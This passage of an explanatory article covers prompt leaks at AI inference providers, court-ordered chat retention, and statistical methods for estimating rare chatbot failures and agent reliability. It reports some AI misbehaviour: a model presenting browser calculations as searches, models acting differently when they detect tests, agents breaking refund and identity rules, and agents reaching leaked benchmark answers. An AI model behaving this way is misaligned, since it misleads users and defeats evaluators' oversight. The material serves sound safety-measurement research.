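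Atlas Cloud, an American company that offered MiniMax's models, had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to keep its customers' data from being processed in China. Its customers had no practical way to check whether this worked. Cybernews quotes Moore as saying that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop", meaning the first service that receives the data.

OpenRouter announced on 22 November, in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), that it had removed three providers and notified all customers who might be affected. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's offering of a particular model. Some of these withdrawals were precautionary and do not indicate a proven leak. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

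ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies the removed companies as Together AI, Phala and Novita. OpenRouter's announcement links to notices from all three but does not say that they are the ones it removed. Their explanations, as ENTER.CO summarises them, have little in common:

- Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a password-like credential on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. An outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July.
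- Phala said that an attacker had taken over a server that handled requests for one model on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November.
- Novita said that a routing mistake had sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself from 28 May to 11 November.

Novita's mistake lasted more than five months and involved no attacker. A customer who had chosen Novita to avoid sending text to MiniMax would have received normal answers the whole time.

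We cannot tell from the experiment what share of consumer conversations leak. Techno-Science points out that the experiment does not show that all AI providers disclose conversations. Dragos sent its requests as a software developer would, and nobody knows how many public chatbots use the same routes. A person who types into ChatGPT on OpenAI's website isn't using OpenRouter. Dragos sells security services, so it has an interest in the subject, although the notices from providers and Atlas Cloud's findings support parts of its account.

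Canary tokens can also give a wrong estimate of a leak's size. They miss anyone who copies a prompt but never uses the secret inside it, so the experiment probably undercounts. But an opened link may mean only that a program scanned the text. Someone using a stolen key to look for passwords is much stronger evidence of theft.

Bitcoinist's *Crypto Security Faces New Test As Rogue AI Agents Emerge* reports that a separate University of California study tested 428 routers, 400 of them free, and that 17 (about 4%) accessed AWS credentials belonging to the researchers. But the researchers found these routers in public online communities, and the 4% doesn't account for how many people use each one. An ordinary user's risk could be far lower or, if one of the 17 is popular, higher.

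Companies can reduce the damage by removing secrets from prompts before sending them. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* warns that this won't catch sensitive data that doesn't look like a key. Software can recognise an AWS key by its fixed format, but a sentence about a miscarriage or a brother's arrest has no such format, and members of the public are more likely to type that kind of secret.

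### Disclosure without a malfunction

In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over copyright and wanted the conversations as possible evidence. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of a user deleting them, but the order required it to keep them, even when the user had no connection with the lawsuit. The obligation to keep new conversations ended that September. Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld her decision in January 2026. Removing names and account numbers helps protect users, but people often describe their lives in enough detail for someone who knows them to recognise them.

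Conversations also become evidence about the people who wrote them. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff, also in New York, ruled that a criminal defendant could not use attorney-client privilege to keep his exchanges with Claude from prosecutors, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose data to the authorities. A transcript in a public court file can also expose relatives and friends the user mentioned, even if they never used the chatbot.

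In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. It excluded some subjects from ad selection, including health, religion and sexual orientation, and at first left out the European Union and the United Kingdom. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. OpenAI matches advertisements to the conversation but says that advertisers cannot read the chats. An advertiser might still infer the subject of a chat from a click. If an advertisement for debt advice appears only in conversations about debt, anyone who clicks on it has probably been discussing debt.

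Whether these are failures of reliability depends on what the product led people to expect. Meta's system consistently treats conversations as its policy describes. Someone who accepts the policy would say the system never fails, while someone who thinks a conversation about a divorce should never influence advertising would say it fails every time. More testing cannot resolve that disagreement, because both people agree about what the system does. Publishing the policy doesn't resolve it either, since few people read privacy policies.

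The deletion button is a clearer case. For several months, most users who pressed it did not get the deletion that OpenAI had specifically promised. OpenAI was obeying a court order it had opposed, so it would be unfair to call this carelessness. But reliability concerns what the product does, whoever is at fault, and a user who deleted a message about an affair in June 2025 did not have it erased as promised.

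### What a test of the model would have missed

Even extensive testing of the models' answers would not have revealed the leaks in these incidents. Some of the text leaked before a model had received it. Moore noticed that one provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before running the model, which suggests that the intruders were copying text as it entered the provider's systems.

Finding these faults requires testing the whole product, and several tests would be easy to run. A company could share a conversation containing an invented word, post the link publicly and search for the word a week later. It could also create two accounts and try to read one account's messages from the other. OpenRouter says it is adapting Dragos's method to check providers continuously and is also examining network connections for requests that providers may be forwarding to others. The network check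 matters because a company that only stores a prompt doesn't trigger a canary.

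## Why safety tests miss rare failures

Companies also test their models' answers before release, typically with hundreds or thousands of queries. A product with many users may receive billions a day. A test that small will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a million conversations, but the failure will soon appear in public use. Basic probability gives the number of such failures to expect and the failure rates that a test with no failures rules out. Newer statistical methods can get more information from a small test, but they rely on assumptions that often don't hold in real conversations.

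### From a failure rate to a number of failures

Let p be the probability that a conversation goes wrong and n the number of conversations. Suppose that p is the same every time and that conversations don't affect one another. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, so all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

The expected number of failures, meaning the average over many repetitions, is np, because each conversation adds p to the total.

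If each conversation has a one-in-a-million chance of failure and a product has a million conversations a day, we should expect one failure a day on average. About 63% of days would have at least one failure, and about 26% would have two or more. The chance of a whole week without one is below 0.1%.

The expected number of failures, np, is close to the chance of at least one failure only when np is small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example and treats the two as equal. When np is 0.01, the chance is 0.995%, which is almost the same. When np is 3, the chance is 95%, and it cannot exceed 100% however large np becomes.

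At a billion conversations a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 1,000 times daily. For this reason, Dorman and Gillman (2026) expect behaviour nobody saw during development to become prominent in public use (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*).

The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers per model to 90 prompts and multiplied each model's failure rate by an assumed number of queries. Its broader definitions of failure included gibberish and answers to prompts the model should have refused. The gap between models varied with the definition.

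### What a clean test rules out

Suppose that testers run n independent conversations and see no failures. The true rate may be zero, or it may be low enough for the testers to have been lucky. Statisticians usually ask which rate would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which means that if n tests produce no failures, 3/n is an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends for small medical trials.

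If 1,000 test conversations produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 0.3%. That would be 3,000 failures in a million comparable conversations, though the true number could be zero. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million conversations without a failure. If one of the original 1,000 had failed, the limit would be about 0.47%.

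Surgeons had the same problem when they reported no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for series of more than 30 patients. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that a trial did not detect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that they can apply it to subgroups, such as an age group. In the chatbot test, if only 50 of the 1,000 conversations involved a teenager, the bound for teenagers would be about 6%, twenty times the overall figure.

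Plain sampling also cannot distinguish between very small risks. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that if the true failure rate is far below 1/n, a test of n samples will nearly always find zero failures, whether the rate is 10^−10 or 10^−20. They tried several other methods of estimating probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, using about 65,000 model runs each time. These methods did better than plain sampling, but they were tested only on models with one to four layers and on artificial strings of tokens.

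### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

An ordinary test records whether one answer to each query was acceptable. Two queries can both get a refusal on that one try, even if one would get a harmful answer once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this difference using each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question.

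Most of the risk often comes from a few queries that are unusually likely to produce a failure. The method therefore uses extreme quantiles of the failure probability, such as the probability that only one query in 1,000 reaches. A test with 1,000 queries gives a rough estimate of that value. A product that receives 100,000 queries will probably also get a one-in-100,000 query. The test is unlikely to contain a query that rare, so developers have to forecast how likely it is to produce a failure.

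Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out values that would otherwise crowd together near zero. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under one of its standard forms, called the Gumbel distribution, the highest scores follow a nearly straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that one query in n exceeds. The researchers find a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a larger n and convert the result back into a probability.

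For example, suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10^−6) and the one-in-1,000 query has a probability of one in 10,000 (10^−4). The tenfold increase in queries has cut the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, the next two tenfold increases each cut it by another third, to about 2.67 and then 1.78. The one-in-10,000 query would then produce a bad answer about once in 460 tries, and the one-in-100,000 query about once in 60. A test can thus help predict that a rare query will regularly produce bad answers, even if every answer in the test was acceptable.

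To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write many queries seeking information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used small samples of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Across all the sample sizes and models in that part of the study, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. These figures imply that the other 28% were off by more than a thousandfold on average, although most of the probabilities were tiny. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones. This advantage is important because an underestimate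 can hide a real failure, while an overestimate causes false alarms and wasted checks, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate from the model without sampling many answers. A real user could get the same information in many other wordings. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full answers and searched them for a revealing keyword. The method forecast 75% of the cases in which a query in the larger set produced the keyword more than half the time but no test query had.

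If each query has its own elicitation probability p_i, the chance of at least one bad answer becomes

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

Jones and colleagues found that the combined risk of a bad answer across many queries can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one. A developer would then have no particular prompt to find and block.

### Sampling from an altered model

Measuring a small elicitation probability by brute force can take thousands of answers to a single query. Angell and colleagues reduced this number with importance sampling, a long-established statistical method. They took answers from an altered copy of the model that was more likely to answer harmfully, then corrected for the alteration. For a query c and k sampled answers x_1 to x_k, the estimate is

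(1/k) Σ_i [p(x_i | c) / q(x_i | c)] h(x_i)

In this formula, p is the probability that the original model would write the answer, q is the probability that the altered copy would, and h is 1 if a judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. If the altered copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Suppose that 50 of 500 sampled answers are harmful and each has this weight. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, testers who sampled 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

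In the experiments, importance sampling matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, which matter more to ordinary users than dangerous instructions. However, those tests used only 20 questions for each behaviour, chosen because they were likely to trigger it. One question asked the model to agree that nine-to-five work is outdated.

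Angell and colleagues also showed how much testers can miss by checking only one answer per question. They put 313 harmful questions, without any tricks to get past safety training, to five small models that anyone can download and run. They first took one answer to each question, with the model always choosing the most likely next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each.

| Model | Questions with a harmful answer: single answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer: 10,000 answers each |
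|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of questions that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000, so the model may still refuse almost every time. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when judged on one answer per question, but they ended ten percentage points apart on this measure.

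Importance sampling can go wrong if the altered copy rarely produces some of the original model's failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. For example, the copy might readily give blunt harmful instructions but hardly ever give warm approval of a harmful act. If the original gives such approval once in 10,000 answers and the copy once in a million, a sample of 1,000 answers from the copy will almost certainly contain none, and the estimate will leave this failure out. If one turns up, it counts as 100 failures and makes the estimate far too high. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but a single run will probably give a figure that is too low.

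*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not use the altered copy. The researchers start many answers with the original model and periodically use signals from inside it to shift effort towards the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in failure. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so outside researchers cannot apply them to ChatGPT or Gemini without the companies' help. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers. They suggest using a simulated user for longer conversations, but the estimate would then depend on how realistically that user behaved.

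### When real conversations differ from the test

The rule of three and both forecasting methods apply to conversations like the ones in the test. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that people may change how they use a model after its release.

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. When one question asked Llama-3.1-8B for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in eight million. It was 28% for a rewording that asked for the "leading method" of encouraging xenophobic "stances". This was the worst of the 25 rewordings, and the one-in-eight-million estimate is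 hard to check. But direct sampling supported the general finding. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of 100 original questions and to 61% of their worst rewordings.

The researchers then used 30% of the reworded questions to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. They split the questions at random, so versions of the same question probably ended up in both groups. The result is therefore better evidence that the method works for new wordings of familiar questions than for new subjects.

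OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic by replaying real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers removed identifying details from conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

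OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when a behaviour's frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the replays predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, cover only disallowed content. On those categories, the replays were right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%, little better than chance. The median forecast of a behaviour's frequency was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

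Some forecasts were much worse. For the model GPT-5.4, the replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. Overall, assuming that each rate would stay the same worked about as well for GPT-5.4 as the replays, which were more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories.

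Replays also tend to miss very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect them to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The replayed conversations also left out some chats, including temporary ones, those with attached files and those from users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People discussing something they want to keep secret may be more likely to choose a temporary chat, so the sample could underrepresent them.

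Each replay also tests only one reply, so it doesn't show how different earlier replies from the new model might have changed what the user wrote later. OpenAI reports that simulating several exchanges brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. This is somewhat reassuring about the behaviours OpenAI tracked, but less so about delusions that grow over weeks.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but almost 100% of those from conventional, mostly artificial test sets. If a model is more careful in conversations it identifies as tests, passing a thousand artificial tests could be weak evidence of how it behaves with the public, even if every result is accurate.

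### When the judge is wrong

Testers can't read a million answers, so they use a model to judge them. All these calculations treat the model's verdicts as correct, but it makes mistakes too.

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 conversations, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. In a million conversations, the judge would flag about 1,000 harmless answers and at most 10 harmful ones. The measured rate would be about a hundred times the true one. People can review the flagged answers and remove the false alarms, but they won't find the failures the judge missed. If the judge misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 tests with no flagged answers is 0.6% instead of 0.3%.

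False alarms could also have raised the figures in the study of 313 questions. With 10,000 answers to each question, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of safe questions as having had a harmful answer. However, false alarms are unlikely to explain most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0%, because the figure for Olmo-3-7B was low. Even if every Olmo-3-7B answer flagged as harmful was a false alarm, the judge's error rate would be only about one in 50,000, assuming its errors were spread evenly over the questions. The same rate would account for about 18% of Llama-3.1-8B's questions. The judge could still have made more mistakes with Llama-3.1-8B's answers than with Olmo-3-7B's.

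Williams and colleagues used the same AI graders before and after each release, which makes the two rates comparable. But if a grader regularly overlooks warm approval of a harmful plan, both rates will be too low and the forecast will still look accurate. Keyword searches can detect whether an answer names a chemical, but they can also miss harmful replies, because a reply that encourages someone to stop taking medicine may contain no word that is suspicious on its own.

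### When failures come in clusters

The rule of three and the formula for the chance of at least one failure both assume that conversations are independent, meaning that one conversation's outcome doesn't change the odds for another. The expected number of failures, np, doesn't require this assumption, provided that p is the average failure rate.

Suppose a product handles a million conversations a day and works perfectly except on one day in 1,000, when a faulty update causes 1,000 failures. It still averages one failure a day, but the chance of any failure on a given day is 0.1%, not the 63% it would be if failures occurred independently. Testers who ran a million conversations on an ordinary day would find no failures.

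Failures can also be concentrated among certain users. For example, a product might fail only those who hint at suicidal thoughts. Someone who has received one harmful answer may well be more likely to receive another, because earlier messages and stored memory influence later replies.

Safety tests often cover fewer independent situations than they have results. If testers run ten scripted conversations 100 times each, they have 1,000 results but only ten situations. A thousand clean results show that the chatbot handles those ten scripts well. But for estimating the share of all situations in which it fails regularly, the sample size is only 10, and the exact upper bound on that share is about 26%.

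A thousand clean tests of one version of a product also don't show how often the company's updates introduce a serious fault. The company would need about 60 clean updates in a row, each tested thoroughly enough to find such a fault, to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of updates introduce one. Testing only when a new model comes out would not be enough, because Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in use than they changed when the next model replaced it. They could not fully separate the causes, because OpenAI had also changed the system messages in the meantime.

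## Repeated runs of the same task: how consistent current models are

Running ten scripts 100 times each shows whether a system handles the same situation the same way every time, but reveals little about other situations. Rabanser and colleagues built their study, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, around such repeated runs. They tested AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a booking database to carry out tasks.

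The study tested agents using 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The GAIA questions require web searches, files or calculations, and each has one short correct answer. In the τ-bench tasks, a simulated customer asks an airline's agent to change a booking or pay a refund. The agent has to follow the airline's written rules, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the right state.

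According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, so much of the remaining variation came from causes such as server load. They also had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways, including the typos and abbreviations of ordinary typing. In further runs, they gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing or changed details such as date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

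### The four scores

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time. If T is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of successful runs on task t, the score is

C = (1/T) Σ_t (2p_t − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 on that task, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. Five successes and five failures both score 1, so a chatbot that encouraged a dangerous act every time would be perfectly consistent. Having few runs also inflates the score. A task that an agent completes half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and the average score would be 0.2.

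Prompt robustness compares the success rate A on reworded instructions with the rate on the originals:

R = min(A_reworded / A_original, 1)

A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.75. Because the formula compares totals, an agent can score 1 even if rewording makes it fail some tasks it used to complete, as long as it also completes the same number of tasks it used to fail.

The Brier score tests whether an agent's confidence is any guide to its success. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better:

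P = 1 − (1/T) Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

Here c_i is the agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, and y_i is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 on a task if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. An agent that always claims 50% confidence loses 0.25 on every task, so it scores 0.75.

The safety score is 1 minus risk, where risk is the probability of a violation times its expected severity. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its airline runs, with an average severity of 0.6, so its risk was about 0.038 and its safety score was 0.962. GPT-4o judged the violations, which included wrong refunds and skipped identity checks.

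### Small gains in two years

The agents' success rates rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, mostly on the airline tasks. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' public record of results.

The tracker also has a page for each model. The figures below come from *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

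| Model | Released | Successful runs | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Brier-based score | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1.000 | 0.380 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.872 | 0.695 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 1.000 | 0.844 | 93.6% |

GPT-5.5 succeeded almost four times as often as Claude 3 Haiku but was only a little more consistent. The paper describes five runs of each task, but its percentages fit three. If there were three, GPT-5.5 got the same result every time on 21 of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on 20 and Claude 3 Haiku on 19. Differences of one task are too small to mean much. Claude 3 Haiku must also have failed every run on at least 16 of its 19 consistent tasks.

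Open-ended tasks produced more variation. GPT-5.5's overall consistency score, which also covers the agent's steps and costs, is 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. Across runs, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to attempt a task.

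Most agents handled tool timeouts and errors well. Rewording the task caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where an agent that misreads a question may start with the wrong search and build on the results. People seldom phrase a request the same way twice, so sensitivity to wording probably matters more for a consumer product than tool failures do.

The newer models were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence was closer to their actual success rates. A model is good at discrimination if it gives higher confidence to the tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even GPT-5.5's score of 0.844 is only slightly above the 0.837 it would have got by claiming 79.5% confidence on every task. A user would therefore learn from the agent's stated confidence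 roughly how often it is right, but not much about whether to trust a particular answer.

The newest models broke far fewer rules than the oldest, and most of their violations were not severe. Errors with money were still the most common. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an earlier study of agents on the airline tasks, reports that in one case an agent refunded $200 when the rules allowed $100, and in another an agent charged $2,010 to a customer with a $1,000 budget, using the wrong payment method.

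### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A programmer who can test each attempt automatically needs only one good answer in several tries. Someone who relies on a chatbot every day needs all of its answers to be acceptable. Researchers therefore use two measures, pass@k for at least one success in k attempts and pass^k for success in all k. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced the second for work such as customer service. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

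pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight tries, but it will succeed in all eight only 43% of the time.

The 43% figure is for an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task. Another agent could also average 90% by always completing the same nine tasks in every ten and always failing the other, and it would succeed eight times in a row on 90% of the tasks. Given enough runs, outcome consistency would be 0.64 for the first agent and 1 for the second, even though their average success rates are the same.

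Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k runs. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, squaring 0.8 gives a 64% chance of succeeding twice in a row, but this method's estimates are too high on average. An unbiased estimate is the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded, which here is 28 of 45, or 62%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) compares the two methods. The unbiased method requires at least k runs of each task, so five runs aren't enough to estimate pass^8. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) used 20 runs for each of 507 business tasks.

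If GPT-5.5 did attempt each airline task three times, its scores imply that it succeeded at least once on 23 or 24 of the 26 tasks and every time on 18 or 19. The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was wider for a newer model, GLM-5.3-Flash, in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis. In one group of 48 tasks, it made every decision correctly in at least one of three attempts for 54% of the tasks, but did so in all three attempts for only 31%. GPT-6 Astra had no gap on another group of tasks, so it got each task right either all three times or never.

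These estimates also assume that one attempt does not affect the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds only if earlier attempts change nothing for later ones. Testers can reset an airline database between runs, but a chatbot with memory may carry a bad answer from one conversation into the next, and p^k would then be the wrong formula.

### Whether capable models make these measures redundant

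A model that never made a mistake would be perfectly consistent, and complete confidence in every answer would be justified. Some people therefore expect reliability to improve automatically as models become more capable, which would make separate measures unnecessary.

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues agree that this objection is correct for a perfect model, but argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers will keep devising harder ones. While models remain imperfect, two with the same success rate can behave very differently. Developers can fix a model that always fails the same identifiable tasks, or stop it from attempting them, but they don't know what to fix or block if a model fails different tasks each time.

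In *New Paper*, an essay about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that people might tolerate unpredictable errors if an agent were right 99% of the time. They doubt that this would be enough for high-stakes work without human review, for which they suggest a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%. They also note that if the trend in their data continued in a straight line, it would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% is about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

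The objection is fairly strong for outcome consistency, because the formula guarantees a sufficiently capable model a high score. If an agent's average success rate is A, its consistency can't be lower than (2A − 1)², which is 0.36 at a success rate of 80%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Prompt robustness has no such minimum, because a model could answer every question correctly as written and still fail when someone rephrases it. A high success rate also doesn't limit how bad the remaining failures are. The objection is therefore weak for prompt robustness and the severity of failures, which probably matter most to a vulnerable user.

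Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who asks for story ideas doesn't want the same ones every time, and a grieving person might find it cold to get the same words of comfort every evening. Rabanser and colleagues reply that developers can leave out or reweight any measure that doesn't suit their product. A chatbot that offers comfort could vary its wording freely as long as no version did harm.

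### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

The airline test originally had 50 tasks. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. In an earlier edition of the results, a version of GPT-5.2 that reasons at length succeeded in 51.6% of runs on all 50 tasks, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*. On the 26 remaining tasks, it succeeded in 67.7% of runs, according to *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and its calibration score was 0.810, up from 0.676 on the full set.

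Calibration improved because a wrong answer key penalises an agent for being confident in a correct answer. Consistency did not reliably improve across the models. If an agent gives the correct answer five times and the key is wrong, it gets five failures, but its consistency score is 1 either way, so repeated runs of a faulty test can produce a stable result that is wrong every time.

Errors can also make agents look better than they are. Some agents could open a file that contained the GAIA answers or find copies of the answers online. The researchers blocked both before publishing their final results. They also corrected their consistency formula after four readers noticed that it gave a score of 0 to any task whose results varied between runs.

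If nearly half the tasks in a flight-booking test were faulty, tests of emotional support probably contain errors too. Those errors are harder to find because clinicians may disagree about the best reply to someone who says he is tired of everything, whereas an airline's rules determine whether a refund should be $100.

### From errands to conversations

These tasks are all errands whose results a computer can check, so the scores don't transfer directly to emotional conversations. A model that books the right flight every time may still flatter a user who is becoming manic. Researchers have also repeated suicide-related questions, but a person or a model judge has to decide which answers are acceptable. The airline study is still a reason for caution, because agents' results varied even on short tasks with written rules, run mostly at temperature zero. Consumer products often allow more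 randomness.

Pan and colleagues add recoverability to the four dimensions, meaning whether people can detect a failure, stop it and reverse or contain its effects. Engineers measure it by the time they need to notice and repair a fault. An airline can take back a mistaken refund, but a chatbot's message can't be undone once the user has read it. The chatbot might still correct itself in the next reply, or the company might notice within the hour, and a test could count how many messages pass before either happens. Pan and colleagues also count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks grounds for an answer and hands the matter to a person, which a test of completed tasks may record as a failure.

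They also warn that the severity of agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures do little damage but a few are catastrophic, which makes average severity hard to measure. Suppose that 999 failures in 1,000 do one unit of harm and the other does 10,000. The true average is about 11, but a sample of 100 failures has a 90% chance of including no catastrophic failure and giving an average of 1. Sampling more failures wouldn't fully fix Rabanser and colleagues' safety score, because its scale treats the gravest violation as only four times as bad as a minor one. That may be adequate for airline bookings, but a reply that contributed to a death would count the same as four minor violations.

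## Simulated conversations with users at risk

Researchers ask clinicians to define a good chatbot answer to a suicidal person, because no database shows whether an answer was good. They also simulate the users, because testing an unproven chatbot on people in a crisis would be unethical. Some researchers ask a chatbot single questions repeatedly. Others hold whole conversations, playing a troubled person themselves or having a second language model do it.

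### One question, a hundred times

Ryan McBain of RAND, an American research organisation, and his colleagues (2025) wrote 30 questions about suicide, ranging from requests for statistics to requests for instructions. Thirteen clinicians rated the risk that a direct answer would help someone harm themselves, and the researchers used the average ratings to sort the questions into five risk groups. According to *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025), the team then put every question 100 times to each of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and two members classified all 9,000 answers. They counted an answer as direct if it gave specific information in reply to the question, and counted refusals and generalities as indirect.

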